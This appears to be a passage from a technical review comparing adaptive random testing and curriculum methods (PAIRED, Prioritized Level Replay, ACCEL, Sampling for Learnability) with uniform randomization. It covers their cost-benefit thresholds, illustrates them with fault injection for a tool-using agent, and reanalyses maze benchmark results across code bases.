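| Failure rate | Tests to first failure: random | Tests: Q-grams | Time without delay: random | Time without delay: Q-grams | Time with delay: random | Time with delay: Q-grams |
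|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 123 | 0.001 s | 0.14 s | 1.2 s | 2.1 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 985 | 168 | 0.10 s | 0.46 s | 13 s | 3.3 s |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,542 | 1,051 | 31 s | 77 s | 616 s | 40 s |
| 1 in 66,000 | 63,816 | 6,191 | 3,103 s | 5,260 s | 6,038 s | 2,521 s |

Without the delay, random testing was faster at every failure rate. With the delay, the Q-gram method was 2 to 15 times as fast as random testing at failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and below. Some of these averages are rough because the experiment reached its three-month time limit before they had settled.

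The tenfold saving in tests is far larger than the bound of one half but consistent with it, because the bound is an average over all the places a bug could be. This experiment used one kind of bug, and a score that happens to favor strings like the failing ones can do much better than the average. The score can also do worse, as it did at 1 in 100.

In the bottom row, the delay accounts for only about 50 of the Q-gram method's 2,521 seconds, so nearly all of the time went on generating and scoring strings of up to 66,225 characters. The number of entropy calculations grows slowly, but each one takes longer for longer inputs.

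Biagiola and colleagues also tested six web applications, where running a test takes seconds and an entropy calculation takes milliseconds. They gave each method eight hours per application, repeated every run five times, and measured coverage but didn't count bugs. All the methods, including random testing, aimed each test at a page transition that earlier tests had not covered, so even the baseline was partly adaptive. On the two simplest applications, random testing covered the most transitions on average, although the differences were not statistically significant. The Q-gram method did best on the harder ones. Across all six, it covered four times as many unique targets (transitions that the competing methods missed) as random testing, but its total coverage was not four times as high.

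### When does spacing pay?

Arcuri and Briand worked out how slow a test must be for the original algorithm to break even, assuming that it halves the number of tests. At 1 failing input in 66,000, with ten candidates, a test must take about 165,000 times as long as one distance calculation. They thought this highly unlikely in practice. But their own timing of 47.7 minutes implies that a distance calculation took roughly a tenth of a microsecond, if they used ten candidates there too. The same formula then gives these thresholds:

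| Failure rate | Distance calculations per test, on average | Shortest test that repays them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 245 | 0.02 ms |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,495 | 0.25 ms |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24,995 | 2.5 ms |
| 1 in 66,000 | about 165,000 | 17 ms |

A function that classifies triangles runs in much less time than any of these thresholds, but a test of a web application or a database server usually takes longer than 17 milliseconds. The objection about overhead is therefore decisive for small, fast functions but weak for whole systems. The threshold for the Q-gram method is about ten entropy calculations at any failure rate.

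Arcuri and Briand proved that the advantage of spreading out tests over random testing shrinks as the failure rate rises, so the method helps most when failures are rare. But finding rare failures takes many tests, and the original algorithm takes longer to choose each one as the search goes on. For rare failures, the method is therefore worthwhile only if the tests are slow to run or a faster algorithm chooses them.

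Distances between test cases become less informative as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, the distance between two random points in a square has a standard deviation of about 48% of its average. With ten inputs, this falls to about 19%, so the farthest of ten candidate test cases is not much farther away than the rest. The gains of up to 52% reported in 2004 came from programs with at most four inputs, so they are weak evidence about programs with many more.

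For the trip agent, selecting the tests would take little time compared with running them. Considering ten candidates for each of 7,140 tests takes about 255 million distance calculations, or perhaps half a minute of computing, while running the tests takes 7,140 rollouts of about twenty model calls each. Defining distance is harder. Chen, Kuo and colleagues say that a distance should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail together. For inputs that aren't numbers, they suggest sorting them into categories and counting the categories in which two inputs differ.

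If the categories are error type and step, a timeout at step 7 is as far from a timeout at step 8 as it is from an authorization error at step 7, even though the two timeouts are much more likely to fail together. With a poor measure of distance, the tester does the extra work of selecting tests but finds failures little faster than with random testing.

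## How do adaptive methods choose the next environment?

Adaptive random testing spreads its tests out but does not use their results. Methods for training reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, use the agent's own rollouts to estimate which levels it should practice more. Most published comparisons with uniform randomization involve PAIRED, Prioritized Level Replay, ACCEL or Sampling for Learnability. All four try to train the agent on levels where it can still improve, but they use different evidence to find those levels, and some need several times as many rollouts as others.

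### Level selection as a game

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) sets out the framework that these methods share. A developer leaves some settings of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze or the fault injected into each tool call, and a second program, the chooser, fills them in. Training is then a game in which the agent earns its return on each level and the chooser earns a payoff that the developer defines.

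In uniform randomization, the chooser gets the same payoff whatever level it picks, so it may as well pick at random. Dennis and colleagues connect this to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, a rule from decision theory for treating all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favors one of them.

To make an agent robust, a designer might instead reward the chooser for lowering the agent's return, but the chooser then does best by making levels that no agent can solve. When Dennis and colleagues trained a chooser this way on mazes, it learned to make the goal unreachable. They also let a chooser push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, raising the permitted force from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over the first 300 training iterations. At full strength, the chooser drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.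 A fault injector rewarded this way would probably learn to disable every tool at step 1.

Regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the return the agent gets there. It is zero on an unsolvable level, where no agent could do better, and on a level the agent has mastered. A method rewarded for regret therefore gains only by choosing levels that some agent could solve but this one doesn't reliably solve.

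Suppose the chooser for the trip agent can pick from only five faults, and the agent earns 1 for a completed trip and 0 otherwise. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Fault | Agent's success rate | Best achievable rate | Payoff for lowering the return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, step 7 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Server error, step 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garbled reply, step 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
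| Invalid parameter, step 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Authorization error, step 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A chooser whose reward rises as the agent's falls gets the same reward from the last two faults, so half the time it could pick an authorization error that no agent can survive. A chooser rewarded for regret always picks the invalid parameter. That fault exposes a real weakness, but the agent never survives it, so it may be a poor one to train on. High regret shows that an agent could do better, but it is little indication of whether the agent will learn to in its next few attempts.

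Dennis and colleagues proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's largest regret over all levels is as small as any agent could make it. If every level also has a clear success or failure, and some single policy (a rule for choosing actions) succeeds wherever success is possible, then the trained agent succeeds on all those levels too. However, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that such guarantees don't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium.

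Faults can also break the assumption that a single policy can succeed in every environment. For example, a temporary overload and a suspended account might both produce the message "request failed", but the agent must retry after the first and switch to another provider after the second. No policy can handle both correctly every time. An agent that picks each response half the time has a regret of 0.5 on both faults. Lowering its regret on one raises its regret on the other, so the adaptive method can keep choosing these faults without the agent learning anything.

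### PAIRED

The best achievable return on a level is usually unknown, so a practical method has to estimate it. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced along with the framework, uses a second agent to do so. It trains three networks: a generator that builds levels, a protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants, and an antagonist, whose results serve as the estimate of what is achievable. Each round has four steps:

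1. The generator builds a level piece by piece. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then one wall block at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates all three networks by reinforcement learning. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

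Coward and colleagues simplified the last step in their version by giving both agents the ordinary reward for the task.

The generator gets no reward for an unsolvable level, because both agents fail. Dennis and colleagues argue that, if faster solutions get a higher reward, the generator gets the most from the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. In the mazes used by *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, for example, the reward for reaching the goal in T steps is 1 − T/250. If the protagonist fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 50 steps and the other in 200, the generator gets 0.8 from the first and 0.2 from the second. As the protagonist masters short mazes, the generator has to build harder ones. The trip agent's reward of 1 or 0 would remove this effect unless the designer subtracted a little for each tool call.

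The faults PAIRED picks depend on what the antagonist has learned. The last column below gives the expected regret estimate when each agent plays each fault four times.

| Fault | Protagonist's success rate | Antagonist's success rate | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, step 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Server error, step 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Garbled reply, step 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
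| Invalid parameter, step 15 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Authorization error, step 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator would learn to produce the invalid parameter. If the antagonist had never survived that fault either, the fault's estimate would be zero and the garbled reply would have the highest estimate. The server error scores 0.44 although the two agents handle it equally well, because the method compares the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average. If both agents have the same success rate p and play twice each, the expected estimate is exactly p(1 − p), which is the learnability score. PAIRED therefore partly rewards environments where the agents are inconsistent, whether or not the antagonist is any better.

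The generator is slow to train because it gets a single reward after building a whole level, and it has to adapt to a protagonist that keeps changing. On a car-racing task, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found that it settled on tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones.

PAIRED adds a second agent, the antagonist, and a level generator. Both agents play every level, so half the environment steps train an agent that nobody will use. At equal environment steps, Coward and colleagues' PAIRED run took 1.7 hours, compared with 1.5 for uniform randomization. Their step count excludes the generator's steps to build levels. Using PAIRED for the trip agent would require training a second language model as the antagonist.

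### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, did without a generator. Random draws supply the levels, and the method decides which ones the agent should play again:

1. With some probability, draw a level the agent has not seen. Otherwise, pick one from the buffer, a store of levels it has played before.
2. Let the agent play the level and learn from it.
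3. Compute a score for the level from that rollout.
4. Record the score and the time, which together set the chance of replaying the level.

The score measures the error in the agent's value estimate, which is its prediction of the return it will get. On a level that the agent always fails, the prediction settles near zero and is accurate, so the score is low. The score is also low on a level that the agent has mastered. It stays high on a level that the agent solves only sometimes, because the prediction is often wrong.

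The replay rule ranks the levels by score and gives each a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β), where β is a setting called the temperature. With five levels and β = 1, the top level gets 44% of the replays and the bottom one 9%. At β = 0.3, the top level gets 88%. The rule then mixes in a second distribution, which favors levels in proportion to the number of episodes since the agent last played them:

Chance of replay = (1 − ρ) × (share by score) + ρ × (share by staleness)

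Staleness matters because a score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level. Suppose ρ is 0.3, the value in Rutherford and colleagues' experiments, and the agent last played the five levels, from highest-ranked to lowest, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 episodes ago. The bottom level's share then rises from 9% to 18%, and the top level's falls from 44% to 31%. Replaying stale levels more often takes little computation and helps to update old scores and catch forgetting. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this rule to choose which stored levels to replay.

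This original version adds almost no computation, because the agent trains on every rollout, including those on new levels, and the training algorithm already computes the value errors. In Rutherford and colleagues' maze experiments, this version took 29 minutes and uniform randomization took 28.

### The robust variant

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues changed one step so that the agent still plays the random levels, but only to score them, without a training update. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one least likely to be replayed only if the new level scores higher.

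The reason for discarding training data is theoretical. The original method chooses some levels by favoring high scores and draws the rest at random. Let q be the share of training levels that come from the buffer, and assume that the scores are exact regrets. At equilibrium, the agent's largest regret can then exceed the lowest possible value by up to 2(1 − q) times the range of possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 1 at q = 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound falls to 0.1 at q = 0.95 and to zero if the agent trains only on the buffer.

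Because the robust version discards updates, at a replay rate of one half it trains on only half of its rollouts and needs two environment steps for every step it trains on. When Rutherford and colleagues gave each method the same number of updates on mazes, the robust version took 39 minutes, a third longer than the original. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues report that on car racing the robust version beat the original at equal environment steps with half as many updates, so skipping updates can help, at least there.

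### Two stand-ins for regret

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also replaced the score. The original counts every prediction error, whether the agent did better or worse than predicted, which they argued can bias the agent toward behavior with highly variable results. They proposed two scores that approximate regret more closely, and most later work uses one of them.

Both scores use V(sₜ), the agent's estimate at step t of the return still to come. The error in that estimate over one step is

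δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when the step went better than predicted. Adding up later errors with shrinking weights gives

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum looks. For a rollout of T steps, the two scores are

Positive value loss = (1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0)

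Maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σ (Rmax − V(sₜ))

where Rmax is the highest return the agent has ever had on that level.

A simplified trip shows how both scores depend on the value estimate. If the agent gets 1 or 0 at the end, γ and λ are both 1, and the estimate stays at v throughout, then Aₜ is the outcome minus v at every step. Positive value loss is 1 − v after a success and 0 after a failure, so it averages p(1 − v), where p is the probability of success. Maximum Monte Carlo is 1 − v if the agent has ever survived the fault, and −v if it never has.

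If the agent's value estimate v equals its success rate p on each fault, positive value loss equals learnability, and maximum Monte Carlo equals the true regret on every fault the agent has survived at least once. If the agent can't tell the faults apart, it predicts the same value for all of them, here the average success rate of 0.31, and the scores change completely.

| Fault | Success rate | Positive value loss, accurate v | Positive value loss, v = 0.31 | Maximum Monte Carlo, accurate v | Maximum Monte Carlo, v = 0.31 |
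|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, step 7 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Server error, step 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Garbled reply, step 4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Invalid parameter, step 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Authorization error, step 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |

With accurate estimates, Prioritized Level Replay would favor the server error under positive value loss and the garbled reply under maximum Monte Carlo. With a shared estimate, positive value loss ranks the nearly mastered timeout first, and maximum Monte Carlo gives the timeout and the garbled reply the same score. The agent has never survived the invalid parameter, so it has no evidence that survival is possible, and none of the four combinations of score and estimate favors that fault even though it has the highest true regret.

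The shared estimate is more realistic for injected faults. At step 1 of the trip, the agent can't know that a fault will come at step 15, so its first 14 predictions are the same whether the fault will be an invalid parameter or a server error. Both scores average over all steps, so when a fault comes late, most of the score comes from predictions the agent made before it had any information about the fault. Rutherford and colleagues found a weak match between these scores and learnability, and they suspect a similar cause, poor value estimates in a robot that sees little of its surroundings.

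Luck distorts maximum Monte Carlo scores as well as learnability scores. When the broken booking service recovers half the time whatever the agent does, one success permanently sets Rmax to 1, so the maximum Monte Carlo score stays at 0.5 even with a perfect value estimate.

### ACCEL

Prioritized Level Replay can only keep what random draws happen to produce. ACCEL also makes new levels by changing good ones:

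1. With some probability, draw a new level and score it without training.
2. Otherwise, pick levels from the buffer and train on them.
3. Make a few small random changes to the levels the agent has just trained on.
4. Run the agent on the changed levels without training, and add them to the buffer if their positive value loss is high.

In mazes, ACCEL usually starts from empty rooms, and each edit adds or removes wall blocks or moves the goal. In the walking task, each edit slightly changes one of eight terrain settings, such as stair height. The edits are random. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested a trained editor on mazes and found that it did no better than random edits.

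Difficulty builds up over many edits. In one maze lineage, agents saved at 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates could all solve the 27th generation's maze, but only the two that had trained longest got a high return on the 63rd.

ACCEL assumes that levels a small edit apart have similar regret. In the five-fault example, with accurate value estimates, it would start from the server error at step 10 and might move it to step 11. The agent probably does about as well there, so that edit is safe. Changing the type of fault is riskier, since one edit could turn a server error, which the agent can get past by retrying, into an authorization error, which it can't get past at all. ACCEL would detect this from the score, because the agent would always fail, but only after running a rollout on the new level. Changes of step and severity therefore probably suit ACCEL best.

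ACCEL can also fill its buffer with variants of a few levels. When the researchers used a smaller buffer and stopped adding fresh random levels, a larger share of the top levels came from just ten ancestors, and the agents did worse on test levels. Similarly, the trip agent would learn little about garbled replies from a buffer full of server errors at neighboring steps.

The agent does not train on the rollouts on new and edited levels, so these are overhead. If the method replays with probability q and follows every replay with an edit, it takes (1 + q)/q environment steps per training step, which is 3 at q = 0.5 and 2.25 at q = 0.8. For the same number of updates on mazes, ACCEL took 369 million steps and the robust version of Prioritized Level Replay took 327 million.

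### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' method drops the value estimate and counts successes. With their default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the agent on each for 2,000 steps, without training, and record its success rate p.
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
4. For the next 50 updates, train on batches of 256 levels, half from the kept levels and half newly drawn at random.
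5. Discard the kept levels and start again.

If an attempt lasts at most 250 steps, as in the ACCEL mazes, 2,000 steps per level allow at least eight attempts. The standard error of a success rate near one half is then at most about 18 percentage points, which is enough for a rough screen. Prioritized Level Replay may base a level's score on a single attempt and leave it unchanged until the next replay.

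For the trip agent, a version that kept the best two of the five faults would keep the server error, with a learnability of 0.25, and the garbled reply, at 0.09. It would draw the two equally often, because it uses the ranking only to decide which faults to keep. It would leave out the timeout, whose learnability is low, and the invalid parameter and the authorization error, whose learnability is zero. The invalid parameter would enter the buffer only after the agent had learned to survive it occasionally by practicing on other faults or on randomly drawn ones. Of the four methods, only PAIRED could have found it sooner, and only because of what its second agent had learned.

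The overhead comes from the scoring runs, which take 10 million environment steps per refresh with the default settings. On the robot-driving task, each update uses a batch of 512 steps on each of 256 levels, so the 50 updates between refreshes use 6.6 million steps.

### How much better must the choices be?

The overheads can be compared by the share of all environment steps that train the agent the developer wants.

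| Method | Steps that do not train that agent | Share that do |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | None | 100% |
| PAIRED | The antagonist's | 50% |
| Prioritized Level Replay, original | None | 100% |
| Prioritized Level Replay, robust, replaying half the time | Scoring new levels | 50% |
| ACCEL, replaying half the time | Scoring new and edited levels | 33% |
| ACCEL, replaying 80% of the time | Scoring new and edited levels | 44% |
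| Sampling for Learnability, robot driving | Scoring new levels | 40% |
| Sampling for Learnability, mazes | Scoring new levels | 12% |

Under the break-even rule, a method that trains on half its steps must choose levels that are informative more than twice as often as random levels, a ratio of 2. ACCEL needs a ratio of 3 when it replays half the time. Sampling for Learnability on mazes needs a ratio of more than 8 across all its training levels. Half of those levels are drawn at random, so the levels it selects need a ratio of about 16. These ratios apply almost in full to language-model agents, whose scoring runs are expensive.

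If half of all random faults are informative, a method that always picks informative ones but trains on only half its steps ties with uniform randomization. Of the methods in the table, only the original Prioritized Level Replay could do better, because it gets its scores from rollouts that also train the agent. But its score requires a value estimate, and GRPO doesn't train a value function. A trainer could instead use p(1 − p) as the replay score, computed from the runs GRPO makes on each task, without extra rollouts.

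## Do adaptive methods beat uniform randomization on maze benchmarks?

Researchers have compared PAIRED, Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL with uniform randomization mostly on one small maze game. The results differ across the three code bases that contain the comparison. Uniform randomization does much worse than level replay and ACCEL in the two older ones, DCD and *minimax*, but about as well as they do in the newest, *JaxUED*.

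### The maze task

The agent must find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid surrounded by a wall. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rules. At each step the agent moves forward, turns left or turns right. It knows which way it is facing but sees only the five-by-five block of squares in front of it, so it has to remember where it has already looked. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner. An attempt usually ends after 250 steps.

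The training generator places the agent, the goal and some wall blocks on random squares. *JaxUED* allows at most 25 or 60 blocks, which is 15% or 36% of the grid. Randomly placed blocks seldom line up into corridors. The test mazes, most of them designed by hand, consist largely of rooms and corridors, and the agent never trains on them. The agent's score is its solve rate, the share of attempts in which it reaches the goal, averaged over the test mazes.

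The test mazes look very different from the training mazes, so uniform randomization does not have the advantage of being tested on the distribution it trained on. If anything, the benchmark should favor a method that selects the few random mazes with long, winding paths.

### What the early papers claimed

To test PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues trained five agents with each method and gave every agent ten attempts at each test maze. Agents trained with PAIRED and with uniform randomization both did well on the easy mazes. On Labyrinth and Maze, two of the hardest, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts, while the agents trained with uniform randomization never reached it. The 18% is only nine successes in 50 attempts, and one good agent out of the five could have produced all nine.

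Jiang and colleagues released the DCD code in 2021 with the robust version of level replay. In DCD, ACCEL has a solve rate of 75%, compared with 71% for robust replay and 62% for uniform randomization. PAIRED reaches only 52%, even in a stronger version than the original, so it had already lost its early lead.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) rewrote these methods in *minimax* to run entirely on a graphics processor, which cut a run of uniform randomization from 63 hours to 3. Uniform randomization fell further behind the two replay methods, mainly because its own result dropped to 55%.

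### The 2024 rerun

Coward and colleagues wrote a third version, *JaxUED*, and gave all the methods the same network and the same values for the settings they have in common. They trained ten agents per method from different random seeds, with a budget of 245,760,000 environment interactions, and measured solve rates on the test suite that *minimax* uses. The table gives the averages and standard deviations across runs.

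| Code base | Uniform | PAIRED | Level replay | Robust replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCD | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.13 | not reported | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| *minimax* | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | not reported | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| *JaxUED* | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| *JaxUED*, at most 25 walls | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.17 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | not reported |

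Robust replay and ACCEL lead uniform randomization by too much for luck with random seeds to explain. With ten runs per method, the standard error of a difference is the square root of (s₁² + s₂²)/10, where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. In DCD, robust replay leads uniform randomization by more than four standard errors, and ACCEL leads it by about seven. In *minimax*, both lead it by about eight.

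In *JaxUED*, level replay and ACCEL each score three points higher than uniform randomization, or 1.0 and 1.3 standard errors respectively. Robust replay and PAIRED score lower than it, both by less than two standard errors.

Most of the change came from the baseline, uniform randomization, which scored 7 points higher in the third code base than in DCD and 14 points higher than in *minimax*. ACCEL scored about the same in all three code bases, and robust replay lost four or five points.

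### Why did uniform randomization improve?

The most likely cause is how the code handles unfinished attempts. Before each training update, the agent plays 256 steps in each of 32 parallel mazes. Suppose it solves its first maze in 120 steps and would need 180 for the second. When the batch ends, it is 136 steps into the second maze.

Level-replay code then loads a new set of mazes, so the agent never gets the reward that was 44 steps away. Long mazes lose the most successes this way, and the hard test mazes are long. The older code did the same for uniform randomization. But in *JaxUED*, a uniform run carries the unfinished maze over into the next batch, and the agent gets a new maze as soon as it finishes one.

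Coward and colleagues didn't run uniform randomization both ways, so they can't say how many of the 14 points come from this change. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because *JaxUED* uses the settings that *minimax* lists for uniform randomization, including the learning rate, discount factor and batch size. The only visible difference is that *JaxUED* lowers the learning rate during the run, which *minimax* doesn't list.

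However, the shared settings in *JaxUED* probably hurt the adaptive methods. *minimax* tuned each method separately, and robust replay and ACCEL did best with three times the learning rate of uniform randomization and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.995. A reward 200 steps away counts for 37% of its value at 0.995 and 82% at 0.999, which could matter in a long maze. *JaxUED* runs every method with the values that suited uniform randomization, so it may put the adaptive methods at a slight disadvantage, whereas the older comparisons put uniform randomization at one. The replay methods in *JaxUED* also still abandon unfinished attempts.

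The training budget also affects the comparison. The older code compared methods after 30,000 training updates, which can give robust replay about twice as many environment steps as uniform randomization. The running times are consistent with this, since robust replay took 119 hours in DCD and uniform randomization took 63.

With a fixed number of steps in *JaxUED*, robust replay trained on only about half its rollouts and still finished within three points of uniform randomization. Each update on the levels it chose must therefore have helped roughly twice as much as an update on random levels, which is about what the break-even rule requires for a tie.

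PAIRED and ACCEL kept their extra steps even in the *JaxUED* rows of the table, because Coward and colleagues followed the older counting rules there to compare code bases. At its replay rate of 0.8, ACCEL used about 1.8 times as many steps as uniform randomization to get its three-point lead.

### The 25-wall result

Coward and colleagues also state that uniform randomization significantly outperforms every other method when the generator may place at most 25 walls. Their reported standard deviations support this only for PAIRED, which trails by 37 points (almost six standard errors). Uniform randomization leads level replay by seven points (1.4 standard errors) and robust replay by eight (1.7), and ten runs per method are too few to establish gaps of that size. The table has no 25-wall result for ACCEL.

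The result is still awkward for adaptive selection. An agent learns little about corridors from open mazes with few walls, so useful training mazes should be rarer at 25 walls than at 60, and by the break-even rule a selector should have more to gain. But a replay method may find nothing worth keeping if almost no random 25-wall maze resembles a corridor maze.

When the limit was lowered from 60 to 25, uniform randomization fell by 15 points and level replay fell by 25 points. The choice of generator mattered far more than the choice between the two methods, which differed by three points at a limit of 60.

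### Reruns in 2026

Mead and colleagues built on the *JaxUED* code and trained eight agents per method, for many more steps than in the 2024 rerun. Their settings give uniform randomization 3.9 billion environment steps, 16 times as many. Most of the extra steps come from larger batches, which Jiang and colleagues had already found to raise solve rates without any change of method. Mead and colleagues tested on eight hand-designed mazes, three of them versions of Labyrinth. The results below are for level replay and ACCEL with the maximum Monte Carlo score.

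| Test mazes | Uniform | Level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labyrinths | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other five mazes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All eight | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the three labyrinths, two of which are mirror images of each other. Uniform randomization already scores close to the maximum on the other five mazes, so the average over all eight is weak evidence about mazes in general. Across all eight, level replay's lead over uniform randomization is 1.2 standard errors and ACCEL's is 1.9. When the researchers scored levels by positive value loss instead, ACCEL stayed at 0.87 but level replay fell to 0.75, just below uniform randomization.

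Extra computation doesn't seem to explain these leads. Mead and colleagues say they compared the methods at equal numbers of training updates, but uniform randomization took more than 11 hours per run, while level replay took about 7 and ACCEL less than 6. The replay methods probably trained on fewer rollouts, as they did in *JaxUED*.

*PACE* also uses the *JaxUED* code, with ten runs per method and a generator that makes denser mazes, typically with about 74 walls. On 12 test mazes, uniform randomization solved 60%, level replay 70%, and robust replay and ACCEL 65% each. Level replay beat uniform randomization on 11 of the 12 mazes, robust replay on eight and ACCEL on six.

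Two features of the experiment weaken its evidence. The researchers searched for the best buffer size, replay probability and temperature using the same 12 mazes on which they report results. Uniform randomization has none of those settings, so only the replay methods could benefit from the search. The results also vary widely between runs. On Maze2, uniform randomization averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is close to the largest possible, so most of those agents must have solved the maze nearly every time or hardly ever. The 95% confidence intervals for the overall scores, computed on the middle half of the results, overlap, running from 0.44 to 0.84 for uniform randomization and from 0.61 to 0.95 for level replay.

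In the three comparisons on *JaxUED* code, ACCEL led uniform randomization by 3, 10 and 5 points. The original level replay led by 3 and 10 points in the two that clearly include it. Since every difference favors the adaptive method, a gain of a few points is more likely than none, but no single comparison establishes it. None of them reproduced the leads of 15 and 18 points from *minimax*. PAIRED no longer leads, since it finished behind uniform randomization in *JaxUED* with twice the steps.

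The largest gains in the 2026 papers came from newer ways of scoring or building levels. *PACE* proposes scoring a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters, and agents trained this way solved 83% of its 12 mazes. Mead and colleagues trained a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. Their agents solved 96% of their eight mazes, though a run took more than twice as long as one with uniform randomization.

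## Do better selection scores restore the advantage?

The replay methods' small leads on mazes could mean that adaptive selection has little to offer or that these methods select levels badly. Level replay and ACCEL choose levels by maximum Monte Carlo or positive value loss, both of which depend on the agent's own predictions of its return. Rutherford and colleagues checked whether these scores identify levels that an agent solves only some of the time, then built a method that counts successes instead.

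### What the older scores pick out

They ran the check in JaxNav, their simulation of a wheeled robot that must drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot senses only its speed, the direction of the goal and the distances to obstacles within six meters. For the best agent trained with level replay, they collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate, from levels it never solved to levels it always solved. They ran ten copies of the agent on each level for 512 steps and compared the scores with the success rates.

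Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. On solvable levels, true regret falls as the success rate rises, so a score that rises with success favors the wrong levels. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much between levels that mastered levels often scored as high as informative ones. The same failure occurs in the shared-estimate case of the five-fault example, where the nearly mastered timeout ranks first.

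A replay method faces a harder task than this test, because random levels don't come in even bins. Most are already mastered, so even a few false alarms per hundred mastered levels can outnumber the informative ones. The levels that each method actually stored, averaged over training and three runs, show the result:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
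| Random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Sampling for Learnability, selected levels | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The four older buffers held levels about as informative as random ones, and easier on average. By the break-even rule, such a method gains almost nothing even if scoring takes no steps. Keeping only the 50 highest-scoring levels didn't help, since their learnability was also very low.

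Rutherford and colleagues also swapped the scores between methods. Level replay and ACCEL improved when they ranked levels by learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo, and Sampling for Learnability got worse when it ranked them by positive value loss. The original Sampling for Learnability beat every swapped version in both JaxNav and Minigrid, so the score matters most, but how a method draws levels probably contributes too.

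### Judging an agent on its worst levels

Most earlier comparisons used a dozen or so hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that such mazes are arbitrary and don't test the main claim for adaptive methods, which is robustness on the worst solvable levels. They therefore report an agent's success rate on its worst α% of 10,000 random solvable levels, measured in a second set of runs. At α = 100 this is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 it covers each agent's own 100 worst levels.

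The second set of runs matters a great deal when each level has few runs. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, simulated an agent that solves each of 2,000 levels exactly half the time and attempts each one four times. If the same attempts are used to rank and score the levels, the worst quarter appears to have a success rate of 0.19. Their procedure ranks levels on one set of attempts, scores them on another, then swaps the two sets and averages the results, which gives 0.49.

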